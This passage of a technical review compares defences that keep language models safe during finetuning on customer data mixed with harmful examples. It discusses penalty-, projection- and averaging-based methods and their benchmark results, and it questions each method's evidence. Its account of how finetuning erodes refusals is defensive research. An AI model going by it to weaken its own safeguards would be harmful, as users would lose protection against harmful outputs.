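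$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Surgery}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\max(0,\,d_h)$$

The default λ is 300. Suppose that half the heads give the sink an average weight of 0.62 on harmful answers and 0.60 on refusals, a divergence of 0.02, and the other half have a negative divergence. Counting negative divergences as zero, the average across all heads is 0.01, so the penalty is 3, which is large for a language model's loss. The penalty is zero once no head has a positive divergence. At each training step, the provider needs a batch of its own harmful answers and a batch of refusals as well as the customer's examples.

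Liu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that positive divergence is connected with harm. First, the number of heads with positive divergence rises with the poison ratio. In models finetuned with Lisa, it went from 553 with clean data to 580 with 50% harmful data. That is a small shift in a model with about a thousand heads, and it could be a by-product of the damage rather than a cause. Second, they switched off heads of each kind after finetuning. If their hypothesis is right, switching off the positive heads should make the model less harmful. They state this as their finding, but their description of the experiment gives the opposite result. One of the two statements must be a mistake, so this evidence is weak.

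It isn't obvious why the penalty should make a model refuse. A head that puts most of its weight on the sink probably adds little to the output, so the penalty should make heads more active on harmful answers than on refusals. The divergence may also arise partly because refusals tend to be shorter than harmful answers. The case for Surgery therefore depends more on its results than on its theory.

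### Surgery's results beside SFT and Lisa

The main tests used full finetuning on 1,000 examples for five epochs. Tiansheng Huang is again among the researchers, so they probably ran Lisa properly. Each table cell gives the harmful score, then the finetune accuracy, when 10% of the finetuning data is harmful.

| Model and task | SFT | Lisa | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 27.6 / 64.7% | 14.8 / 69.5% | 8.9 / 68.5% |
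| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 34.2 / 94.5% | 18.7 / 95.0% | 9.4 / 94.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 31.0 / 90.3% | 22.7 / 91.0% | 7.4 / 88.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 27.3 / 77.0% | 32.2 / 74.9% | 8.2 / 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 27.3 / 90.7% | 17.2 / 86.4% | 11.3 / 89.7% |

Surgery had the lowest harmful score in every row, and its largest loss of accuracy against SFT was 1.7 points, on AG News. Lisa lost 4.3 points of accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B and was less safe than SFT on Gemma-2-9B. SafeGrad, however, removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety training. On Gemma-2-9B, it was 3.3 points more accurate than Surgery (80.4%), but its harmful score was 1.3 points higher (9.5).

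The comparison with Lisa looks different when the poison ratio varies. These are harmful scores for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K:

| Method | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.1 | 21.0 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Lisa | 11.3 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Surgery | 5.5 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.3 |

When the share of harmful data rose from zero to 20%, the score increased by 12.9 points with SFT, 3.5 with Lisa and 3.8 with Surgery. So Surgery was no better than Lisa at limiting the damage from harmful examples. It was safer because its score on clean data was already nearly 6 points lower than Lisa's. The penalty apparently works as extra safety training during finetuning. A provider may well want that, but might get a similar gain by improving the model's safety training once, before customers finetune it.

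The harmful examples in the customer's data, the examples used in the penalty and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails. This shared source doesn't explain the whole effect, since Surgery also scored 9.5 on the separate HarmBench prompts, compared with 20.8 for Lisa and 28.8 for SFT. A harder test would include a kind of harm in the customer's data that the penalty's examples don't cover.

Surgery is sensitive to its settings, too. On Llama-3-8B, any λ from 10 to 500 gave a harmful score between 8 and 11. On Qwen2.5-14B, raising λ from 300 to 500 doubled the harmful score to 22.2 and lowered accuracy to 86.7%. The learning rate matters even more:

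| Learning rate | SFT | Lisa | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 14.8 / 47.7% | 13.7 / 58.9% | 1.5 / 19.4% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 27.6 / 64.7% | 14.8 / 69.5% | 8.9 / 68.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 43.2 / 8.7% | 27.9 / 14.7% | 23.3 / 6.2% |

At the lowest rate, Surgery has a harmful score of 1.5, but its accuracy is 28 points below SFT's, probably because the penalty dominates training and interferes with the task. At the highest rate, all three methods fail at mathematics, so the useful range for a provider is narrow. At the middle rate, Surgery is both safer and more accurate than SFT is at the lowest or highest rate, so its protection there isn't just a result of learning less.

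Surgery took 0.24 hours per run, compared with 0.19 for SFT and 0.42 for Lisa. Surgery needed 5 GB more memory than SFT, and Lisa needed 51 GB more, probably in part because the checkpoint Lisa stores is a copy of the whole model under full finetuning.

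## SaLoRA, AsFT and SPF: blocking only the weight changes that weaken safety

SaLoRA, AsFT and SPF restrict the direction in which the weights move instead of the distance. If safety depends on only a few directions, the weights could move a long way in the others, and the model could learn the customer's task in full. Freezing a layer, by contrast, blocks useful changes to it along with harmful ones, and a penalty on weight distance limits both.

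### Subspaces and projections

A direction in weight space gives the proportions in which the weights change together. A subspace is the set of all changes that one can make by combining a few chosen directions. Take k directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and write them as the columns of a matrix U. Any update Δ then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = UU^\top\Delta + (I-UU^\top)\Delta$$

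Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. UUᵀΔ, the projection of Δ onto the subspace, is the part of Δ that lies inside it. The remainder is at right angles to the subspace. A defence that blocks the subspace removes UUᵀΔ and keeps the remainder.

Suppose a model has two weights. Its refusal score rises along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), and its task score rises along (0.8, −0.6). Finetuning would change the weights by (2, −4). The dot product of this update with each direction gives the change in each score, which is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 4 = −2 for refusal and 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4 for the task. The update's projection onto u is −2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6), and subtracting it from the update leaves (3.2, −2.4).

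| Update | Change in refusal score | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −4), as proposed | −2 | +4 |
| (1, −2), half as long | −1 | +2 |
| (3.2, −2.4), with the harmful part removed | 0 | +4 |

Halving the update halves both the damage and the learning, whereas the projection removes all the damage without reducing the learning. The projection works this well because the two scores depend on perpendicular directions and u is known exactly. Neither condition is guaranteed in a language model.

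### SaLoRA: a fixed projection inside each adapter

LoRA changes a layer's output by adding BAx for an input x. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, put a fixed matrix C in front of the adapter, so that the layer computes

$$W'x + CBAx,\qquad C = I-U_CU_C^\top$$

To find U_C, SaLoRA runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and collects the outputs of each layer that will get an adapter. It then uses a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the data lies along them, to find the 32 strongest directions in those outputs. Training updates A and B as usual, but C removes anything they would add along these 32 directions. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, C blocks less than 1% of the directions.

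For a given input, the layer's output along the protected directions therefore can't change, however long training lasts. But the input can change, because the adapters in earlier layers alter what reaches this one. It is also unclear how closely the 32 directions relate to safety. The procedure never compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may pick directions in which the layer's outputs are large for any text.

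C also makes the adapter harder to train. Li and colleagues compensate by using the customer's data to choose the starting values of A and B, based on directions in which the layer responds strongly to that data. They subtract the adapter's initial contribution from the frozen weights (W′ above), so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training starts.

They finetuned four models for one epoch on the Alpaca instructions, with no harmful examples added. The table gives harmful scores at LoRA rank 16. Safe LoRA, an earlier method, projects the adapter only after training.

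| Model | Before | LoRA (SFT) | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

SaLoRA prevented most of the damage, and made Mistral safer than it had been before finetuning. The prompts used to build C and the test prompts came from the same collection, AdvBench, which favours the method. The experiments also don't show what happens when a customer uploads harmful examples.

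SaLoRA also seems to improve accuracy. On eight commonsense tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 59.2% with LoRA and 62.9% with SaLoRA at rank 16, and 60.5% and 62.3% at rank 32. Much of the difference comes from HellaSwag, where LoRA scored only about 32%. Excluding HellaSwag, SaLoRA is 1.9 points more accurate than LoRA at rank 16 and 0.3 points less accurate at rank 32.

The projection itself probably lowers accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave SaLoRA the usual LoRA starting values, it did worse than plain LoRA, which they attribute to C's effect on the gradients. The accuracy gain therefore comes from the special starting values, which might help ordinary LoRA too. The nearest comparison is PiSSA, an undefended LoRA variant that also takes its starting values from a decomposition of the weights. PiSSA was 1.7 points less accurate than SaLoRA at rank 16 but 0.2 points more accurate at rank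 64.

The overhead is small. Preparing C and the starting values took 0.12 hours, and training took 2.98 hours instead of 2.95.

### AsFT: staying close to the direction of safety training

AsFT needs no harmful prompts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, take their direction from two sets of weights that the developers of many open models publish: the safety-trained model and the base model it was made from. The difference between them, d, is called the alignment direction. AsFT adds a penalty on the part of the update ΔW that is at right angles to it:

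$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\lVert(I-C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2,\qquad C=d\,(d^\top d)^{-1}d^\top$$

SaLoRA blocks only the weight changes inside a subspace connected with safety, whereas AsFT does nearly the opposite, penalising all weight changes except those along the alignment direction.

Yang and colleagues base their argument on two measurements. They finetuned Llama-2-7B on up to 500 harmful examples and found that the resulting update was almost at right angles to d, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. They also moved the weights of three models in different directions until safety failed, and could move them 13 to 67 times farther along d than along the harmful direction.

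The harmful updates were nearly perpendicular to d, but this doesn't show that such updates are usually harmful. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. Useful updates are probably nearly perpendicular to d too, and Yang and colleagues report no cosine for them. They cite earlier work in which moving the weights in random directions, within a certain range, left safety intact.

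AsFT's penalty depends on whether d in the formula is a single direction or a matrix. If d is a single direction, an update with a cosine of 0.0006 has more than 99.9999% of its squared length at right angles to d, so the penalty is almost identical to the one in L2SP, which limits weight distance in every direction. If d is a square matrix of full rank, C equals the identity and the penalty is always zero. The code must therefore use either the single-direction version or some approximation.

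An ablation fits the idea that AsFT is mainly a distance penalty. Penalising movement along d instead of at right angles to it did not improve safety, as expected when only one direction among millions is restricted. A variant for models without published base weights estimates the harmful directions from harmful data and penalises only those. Its average harmful score on AG News was 9.0, compared with 3.2 for the standard version and 14.8 for SFT. The baselines don't include a well-tuned L2SP, which would show whether the alignment direction matters.

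The results are good whatever the explanation. This table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat finetuned with rank-8 LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score followed by the accuracy.

| Task | SFT | Lisa | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 48.0 / 94.50% | 5.6 / 93.58% | 11.2 / 89.24% | 6.0 / 93.32% |
| AG News | 17.6 / 84.30% | 16.8 / 81.80% | 5.6 / 81.20% | 4.0 / 84.30% |
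| GSM8K | 56.0 / 23.8% | 16.0 / 19.4% | 36.0 / 23.6% | 14.4 / 26.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 20.4 / 49.80% | 4.8 / 57.30% | 5.2 / 54.70% | 3.2 / 58.90% |
| Mean | 35.5 / 63.10% | 10.8 / 63.02% | 14.5 / 62.19% | 6.9 / 65.63% |

Nearly all the published harmful scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests a test set of only 250 prompts. With so few prompts, the differences in harmful score between AsFT and Lisa on SST-2, GSM8K and AlpacaEval are too small to mean much. Lisa's main disadvantage is its GSM8K accuracy, which is 6.6 points lower than AsFT's.

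AsFT's harmful score stayed low as the share of harmful data rose. On AG News with 20% harmful examples, it was 6.0, compared with 46.8 for SFT. However, AsFT reduced accuracy on some newer models. On the same task with 10% harmful data, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.9% for Qwen-2-7B and from 88.3% to 86.6% for Gemma-2-9B, while it rose 2 points for Llama-3-8B. Yang and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.1 and 10, since accuracy fell at higher values.

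*CSULoRA* (2026) also uses the difference between safety-trained and base weights, but it adjusts the adapter after training and weakens the unwanted parts gradually.

### SPF: checking each update against one refusal

SaLoRA and AsFT fix their directions before training starts. SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning), developed by Zhang and colleagues, estimates the direction again at every step, from a single safety example. In most of the experiments this was a question about bypassing safety checks, paired with a short refusal. Each step goes as follows:

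1. Compute the task gradient g_u on a batch of the customer's data, and the safety gradient g_s, which is the gradient of the loss on the refusal.
2. Multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. If the sum is zero or positive, the task update doesn't conflict with the refusal, and the optimiser applies it unchanged.
3. If the sum is negative, take the safety gradient G_s for each weight matrix and find its k strongest directions, U_k, by singular value decomposition.
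4. Remove those directions from the task gradient G_u for the same matrix and apply what is left:

$$G = G_u - U_kU_k^\top G_u$$

The default k is about 10. Zhang and colleagues justify this small value by measuring how much of each gradient's squared size lies in its top 10 directions. The share was 85% to 90% for safety gradients across three models, compared with 32% to 48% for mathematics and database queries. The main directions from a single safety example also overlapped by more than 80% with those from a full batch.

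The low number of directions may be partly due to something that has little to do with safety. The gradient of a weight matrix on one example is a sum of single-direction terms, one per token, so a short answer can only produce a gradient with few directions. Refusals are short and use the same few phrases, while worked solutions are longer and more varied. The low number of directions is still useful for SPF, but it doesn't show that a model's safeguards as a whole depend on only ten directions per matrix.

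Zhang and colleagues trained for five epochs on three kinds of data. The harmful scores here are for HEx-PHI prompts.

| Finetuning data | Model | Before | SFT | SPF | Task score: SFT | Task score: SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 | – | – |
| | Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 | – | – |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 84.9% | 84.7% |
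| | Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| SQL queries | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

SPF kept almost exactly the safety that each model had before training on harmful examples, and lost at most half a point on the tasks. Mistral's fall from 23.6 to 1.8 on GSM8K is harder to explain, because SPF never trains on its safety example. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some task updates happen to strengthen refusals. SPF applies those in full and trims the ones that weaken refusals, so safety can only improve. If that is right, a model might also start to refuse harmless requests, but they report no test for this.

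A harder test mixed GSM8K with the harmful examples and compared SPF with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B. Before finetuning, the model solved 76.7% of the GSM8K problems.

| Method | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy | Safety examples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 97.4 | 84.9% | 0 | 1.26 hours |
| SafeInstr | 29.4 | 82.7% | 1,000 | 1.66 hours |
| BackdoorAlign | 19.5 | 81.0% | 500 | 1.49 hours |
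| Lisa | 12.6 | 83.2% | 500 | 1.52 hours |
| DeepAlign | 1.5 | 83.6% | 256 | 1.98 hours |
| SPF | 0.0 | 84.7% | 1 | 1.61 hours |

BackdoorAlign mixes in safety examples that contain a secret trigger, which the provider then adds to every prompt. DeepAlign is a method from Qi and colleagues, but it may not be constrained SFT. SPF took 28% more time than SFT. The accuracy gaps between Lisa, DeepAlign and SPF are under 2 points and could be due to chance, but the differences in harmful score between SPF and Lisa are too large to be due to chance.

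### Do other defences fail because they are static?

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier finetuning-stage defences for treating safety as a static constraint. They write several of them, including Lisa, as versions of one weighted loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

The provider fixes α before training, and it stays the same however the two losses interact. In tests on four tasks, the range of α that gave both reasonable safety and a useful gain in accuracy was fairly wide for database queries and narrow for mathematics. Some of the ranges hardly overlapped, so a provider can't choose one value that suits all customers.

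They also trained for up to 20 epochs with each defence. The table gives harmful scores after 5 and 20 epochs.

| Method | Harmful data, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful data, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | SQL, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 1.5 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SFT | 95.5 → 100 | 98.8 → 100 | 7.6 → 14.5 | 28.5 → 45.0 |
| SafeInstr | 25.4 → 64.7 | 22.8 → 55.6 | 4.5 → 13.5 | 20.0 → 38.5 |
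| Lisa | 12.0 → 55.8 | 14.2 → 41.3 | 4.2 → 11.9 | 14.8 → 32.4 |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0 → 46.3 | 13.1 → 37.6 | 3.4 → 9.0 | 12.6 → 28.9 |
| DeepAlign | 4.6 → 26.4 | 8.9 → 25.1 | 2.9 → 7.3 | 10.8 → 25.0 |

Every defence weakened with longer training, even on harmless data. On the SQL task, Lisa after 20 epochs was less safe than SFT after 5. In the *Antidote* experiments, Lisa and LDIFS also lost much of their effect over more epochs. Zhang and colleagues report that SPF's harmful score instead fell towards zero as training continued, while its accuracy on GSM8K with Llama stayed above 84%.

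The experiment shows that these defences erode, but not that they erode because they are static. The weighted loss leaves out Lisa's proximal term, whose reference point moves throughout training, and constrained SFT adjusts its weights as the model drifts. SPF also differs from the other methods in several ways. The ablations don't include a version of SPF with directions computed only once, at the start, which would isolate the benefit of updating them.

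### When blocking a direction must reduce accuracy

A projection is free only if the task doesn't need the blocked direction. Let c be the cosine similarity between the task gradient g and a single blocked direction. For a small step, the improvement in the task loss is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and after projection this becomes

$$\lVert(I-uu^\top)g\rVert^2=(1-c^2)\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

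Projection removes 1% of the improvement per step at a cosine of −0.1, 64% at −0.8, and all of it at −1. In the two-weight model, suppose the task score rises along (0, −1), which has a cosine of −0.8 with u. The update (0, −5) would raise the score by 5, but projection changes the update to (2.4, −1.8), which raises the score by only 1.8.

That extreme is realistic for some customers. A security firm may want a model to explain attacks that it currently refuses to discuss, so the task is partly to make the model refuse less. SPF would treat the updates that reduce refusals as conflicts and remove much of the change the firm is paying for.

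Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine between safety and task gradients fluctuated around zero during training on ordinary tasks and was often negative. It was strongly negative for harmful data. Values near zero would explain why SPF reduces accuracy on mathematics and SQL so little.

Blocking more directions interferes more with learning the task. Zhang and colleagues prove that projecting out k directions slows learning by at most a factor of r/(r − k), where r is the number of rows in the weight matrix. With 4,096 rows and k = 100, that is a slowdown of at most 2.5%. In their experiment, however, mathematics accuracy fell noticeably at k = 100. The proof assumes that the safety directions are random and unrelated to the task gradient, which contradicts their finding that the two often conflict. The drop in accuracy suggests that the task uses these directions more than it would by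 chance.

### Independent tests of the overlap

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one. The researchers took the difference between safety-trained and base weights, as AsFT does, and ranked its directions by strength. They then finetuned each safety-trained model on mathematics problems, with 20% of them replaced by harmful examples, and kept only the part of the resulting weight update that lay in the chosen directions. The results for Qwen2.5-3B are typical. GPT-4o-mini graded harmfulness from 1 to 5.

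| Part of the update kept | GSM8K accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before finetuning) | 61% | 1.47 |
| Strongest half of the alignment directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| Random half of the alignment directions | 64% | 1.62 |
| Equal number of purely random directions | 64% | 1.57 |
| All (SFT) | 73% | 1.99 |

Keeping the update within the strongest alignment directions was no safer than keeping it within random ones. Removing those directions from the update, which is closer to what SaLoRA and SPF do, reduced accuracy faster than removing random directions and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. The researchers conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect, whether it teaches mathematics or compliance with harmful requests.

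They also measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, except in models that the researchers had safety-trained themselves, where the greatest overlap was between the useful update and the safety training. If safety had its own subspace, harmful finetuning and safety training should have overlapped most, since one undoes the other.

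This is strong evidence against the reasoning behind AsFT and Safe LoRA, but weaker evidence against SPF. Ponkshe and colleagues projected finished updates, whereas SPF projects each step, so the model can still learn the task another way. SPF also takes its directions from current gradients rather than from weight differences. SaLoRA computes its directions once, before training, from the original model's activations on harmful prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues group it with the weight-difference methods, but their test on activations is more relevant. Harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping directions, and in some models two sets of harmful prompts had less in common with each other than with the useful prompts. The 32 directions that SaLoRA blocks may therefore also matter for useful work.

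A separate objection is that training can bend towards the safety-sensitive directions as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens even on a harmless task whose gradient starts at right angles to those directions, if the task's loss surface is curved in a certain way. Early in training, the movement into those directions grows at least with the square of the training time t. The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, and therefore at least with t⁴. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the loss of safety by 16.

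The proof describes training with no defence. A projection applied at every step would stop movement into the original sensitive directions, but these directions may change as the weights do, and SaLoRA keeps them fixed. SPF recomputes them, but curvature can still increase the safety loss. Zhang and colleagues' bound allows a rise at each step proportional to the square of the learning rate. The bound also assumes that the projection removes the whole conflict, but the top ten directions leave out 10% to 15% of the safety gradient's squared size.

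*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) questions whether conflicting gradients are the main cause of the damage. It compares harmless training sets chosen for high conflict with safety, for low conflict and at random, and all three weakened safety comparably. Conflict is therefore enough to cause the damage but isn't necessary for it. On low-conflict data, SPF might seldom have a conflict to remove, which makes its near-zero harmful scores on harmless tasks more surprising and an independent replication more valuable.

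## Ordinary finetuning with careful settings and weight averaging

Researchers claim that most of these defences beat SFT, which they usually run at a single learning rate. The provider chooses the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so choosing them well is a possible defence. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of the safety loss from finetuning on harmless data.

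### How much the settings matter

Kim and colleagues finetuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. They started with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8, then varied both, along with the number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation generally made the model safer at similar quality. They measured harmfulness as the percentage of 520 harmful prompts that the model answered without a stock refusal phrase. With the best settings, this fell from 15.96% to 4.62% for Dolly and from 18.46% to 8.08% for Alpaca.

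They argue that the model stays safe only within a small region around the starting weights, and that large or noisy updates push it out of that region. When they added random noise to the weights, the model stopped refusing at a noise level that had only slightly reduced its general quality. Runs that ended farther from the starting weights also tended to have higher harmful scores.

The choice of data mattered at least as much. Finetuning on ORCA, a third harmless dataset, gave harmful scores of 0.0 with 15,000 examples and 0.19 with 50,000. LoRA alone lowered the score on Dolly from 15.96 to 3.72. Most experiments on harmful finetuning use LoRA, so their SFT baselines may already include part of this benefit when the data is harmless.

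### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also propose an exponential moving average, a second set of weights that follows the trained weights with a delay. If θ_t is the model after step t, the average is

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

The weight average starts at the safety-trained weights θ₀, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it moves. If a single weight starts at 0 and training raises it by 1 at every step, then with η = 0.25 the average is 1.69 after the second step and 0.25 × 1.69 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.67 after the third.

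| Step | Trained weight | Average, η = 0.25 | Average, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 0.56 |

The weight average blends the starting weights with all the later ones, so it can't be farther from the start than the farthest point training reached. This limits weight drift without safety data or a penalty in the loss. The provider only has to store the average and deliver it instead of the last trained weights.

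Averaging limits drift only weakly unless η is very close to 1. After t steps, the starting model's share of the average is η to the power t. With η = 0.9, that share is 73% after three steps, and with η = 0.25 it is only 1.6%. One pass through Dolly takes at least 900 steps, which leaves both shares practically zero. Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. At either value, the formula would produce almost the same model as SFT.

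Their results still differ greatly from SFT's, so the code probably doesn't follow the formula. One clue is that updating the average every ten steps instead of every step raised the harmful score from 2.70 to 12.69, whereas under the formula, less frequent updates should keep the average closer to the starting weights and make it safer.

The code may instead blend the trained weights with the original model and continue training from the blend. In the example with η = 0.25, the weight would then settle at 3 with blending at every step, or at 30 with blending every ten steps. This would put a fixed limit on how far the weights move from the original, similar in effect to L2SP. But it wouldn't explain the result at η = 0.4, where the model should have stayed even closer to the original, yet its quality score fell to 3.29, well below SFT's 4.46.

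### Results on harmless data

Each cell gives the harmful score, then the score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks for which GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. The obedient-identity data is the kind Qi and colleagues used against constrained SFT, and here it has only ten examples.

| Training data | SFT | SFT, best settings | SFT with safety data mixed in | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
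| Dolly | 15.96 / 4.46 | 4.62 / 4.89 | 4.81 / 4.30 | 2.70 / 4.33 |
| Alpaca | 18.46 / 4.98 | 8.08 / 4.67 | 9.81 / 4.97 | 3.08 / 5.38 |
| Obedient identity | 45.77 / 3.03 | 0.0 / 3.03 | – | 0.0 / 4.62 |

Better settings did about as well as mixing in safety data, which supports the main argument. Weight averaging lowered the harmful score further, and it also worked on Dolly with two other models. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 63.46 with SFT to 13.27 with the best settings and 3.08 with averaging, while Phi-3's fell from 49.04 to 18.27 and 1.54. Disguised harmful requests were much harder to resist. The averaged Qwen model still had a harmful score of 70.55 on these requests, compared with 83.10 for SFT.

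The best settings lowered Llama-2's score on harmless prompts written to resemble disguised attacks from 80.48 with SFT to 74.76, a drop that didn't appear in the MT-Bench results for Dolly. Weight averaging kept the score at 80.00.

None of these experiments mixed harmful answers into useful data, so they don't test the usual attack. In their survey, Huang and colleagues recommend a learning rate of 0.00001 for a finetuning service because the model then learns SST-2 well without a large rise in its harmful score. But in the results they present with this advice, the score rises substantially with the poison ratio. A low rate therefore seems to help mainly when the data is harmless.

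Other researchers think poor settings are not the only cause of the conflict between safety and learning. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits that depend on how similar the safety and task data are and on the shape of the safety loss. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SPF, found conflicting gradients even on mathematics and database queries. Both views can be right, because a badly chosen learning rate can reduce safety without improving accuracy, and further accuracy may still require giving up some safety once the settings are good.

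### Independent tests of several defences

Defences are hard to compare because research groups rarely use the same data. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, found that over 60% of 24 recent methods used a combination of datasets that no other method used. Their toolkit puts several defences in one codebase. It covers seven tasks, including SST-2, GSM8K and Alpaca, with 0%, 5% or 30% of the examples replaced by harmful ones from BeaverTails.

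Their first experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 LoRA. The comparison they discuss has only one finetuning-stage defence, Lisa, alongside SFT and Vaccine, which acts during safety training. The ranking depended on the poison ratio:

- On clean data, Lisa was the least safe. Between 12% and 25% of harmful prompts got an answer without a refusal phrase under SFT and Vaccine, compared with up to 39% under Lisa.
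- With 30% harmful data, Lisa was the safest. On Alpaca its harmful score was 18.6, while SFT and Vaccine both scored 38.5.

Lisa's poor result on clean data may come from its safety examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat already refuses nearly all harmful requests, but many safe answers in BeaverTails give explanations or advice instead of refusals. If Hossain and colleagues used BeaverTails for Lisa's safety phases, as in the original experiments, those phases may have taught the model to refuse less often.

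Timing may partly explain the good result on Alpaca. With 50,098 examples in batches of 64, the run takes about 783 steps, while one Lisa cycle takes 750 (75 on safety data and 675 on user data). If each cycle begins with safety data, as in the original method, the run ended 33 steps into the second safety phase, when the model is safer than at the end of a user phase.

Hossain and colleagues gave every method the same training schedule, but they don't report tuning any of them. They took most of the schedules from earlier papers, including the one that introduced Lisa, and kept Lisa's penalty strength at ρ = 1 throughout, so the shared settings weren't equally tuned for each method. The results they discuss cover MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but not accuracy on the customers' tasks. SFT and Lisa had nearly the same scores on both benchmarks.

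Starting from the same chat model, Hossain and colleagues report MT-Bench scores of about 6.8 to 7.0 for SFT, while Kim and colleagues report 3.0 to 5.0 in their weight-averaging experiments. The two groups used different judges, but so large a gap suggests that Kim and colleagues' finetuning damaged the model's general ability. Their higher MT-Bench scores with averaging may therefore mean that averaging reduced this damage rather than that the model learned more.

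The toolkit's successor, *TamperBench*, tests 21 open models but leaves out finetuning-stage defences, which can't protect a model that anyone can download. Its results still show how much a defence's settings can matter. Tuning Booster on Qwen3-8B lowered harmfulness after a mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither of the two defences that the researchers tuned gave much protection against a full-strength attack, whatever the settings.

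In their 2026 survey of finetuning security, Li and colleagues tested Lisa and SaLoRA on small recent models. For Lisa, they mixed 200 harmful examples into 2,000 examples from SST-2. For SaLoRA, they used Alpaca with 5% harmful examples, a kind of test the original SaLoRA experiments didn't include.

| Defence | Model | Harmful score: SFT | With defence | Accuracy: SFT | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
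| Lisa | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.0 | 78.5 | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| Lisa | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 90.0 | 77.5 | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| SaLoRA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 96 | 84 | – | – |
| SaLoRA | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 94 | 88 | – | – |

Both defences helped, but at least three-quarters of the answers were still harmful. SaLoRA's improvement on Qwen is small enough to be chance, because the test had only 100 prompts. Li and colleagues' accuracy figures can't support their conclusion that Lisa doesn't reduce task performance. Three different models reached exactly 53.0% with SFT, which is close to guessing between two labels. Either the models hadn't learned the task or the scoring was faulty.

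### A fixed learning rate for SFT

The most damaging flaw in the usual comparison is that researchers run SFT at one learning rate and treat the result as the best it can do. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) observes that researchers usually run each experiment once with fixed settings and generally have not tried different learning rates. A learning rate that is too high makes SFT look unsafe, and any defence that slows learning then looks like an improvement.

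The remedy is to train each method at many settings and plot harmful score against accuracy. These invented numbers show how the conclusion can change:

| Method | Learning rate | Accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Low | 60% | 12 |
| SFT | Medium | 68% | 20 |
| SFT | High | 70% | 40 |
| Defence | High | 67% | 22 |

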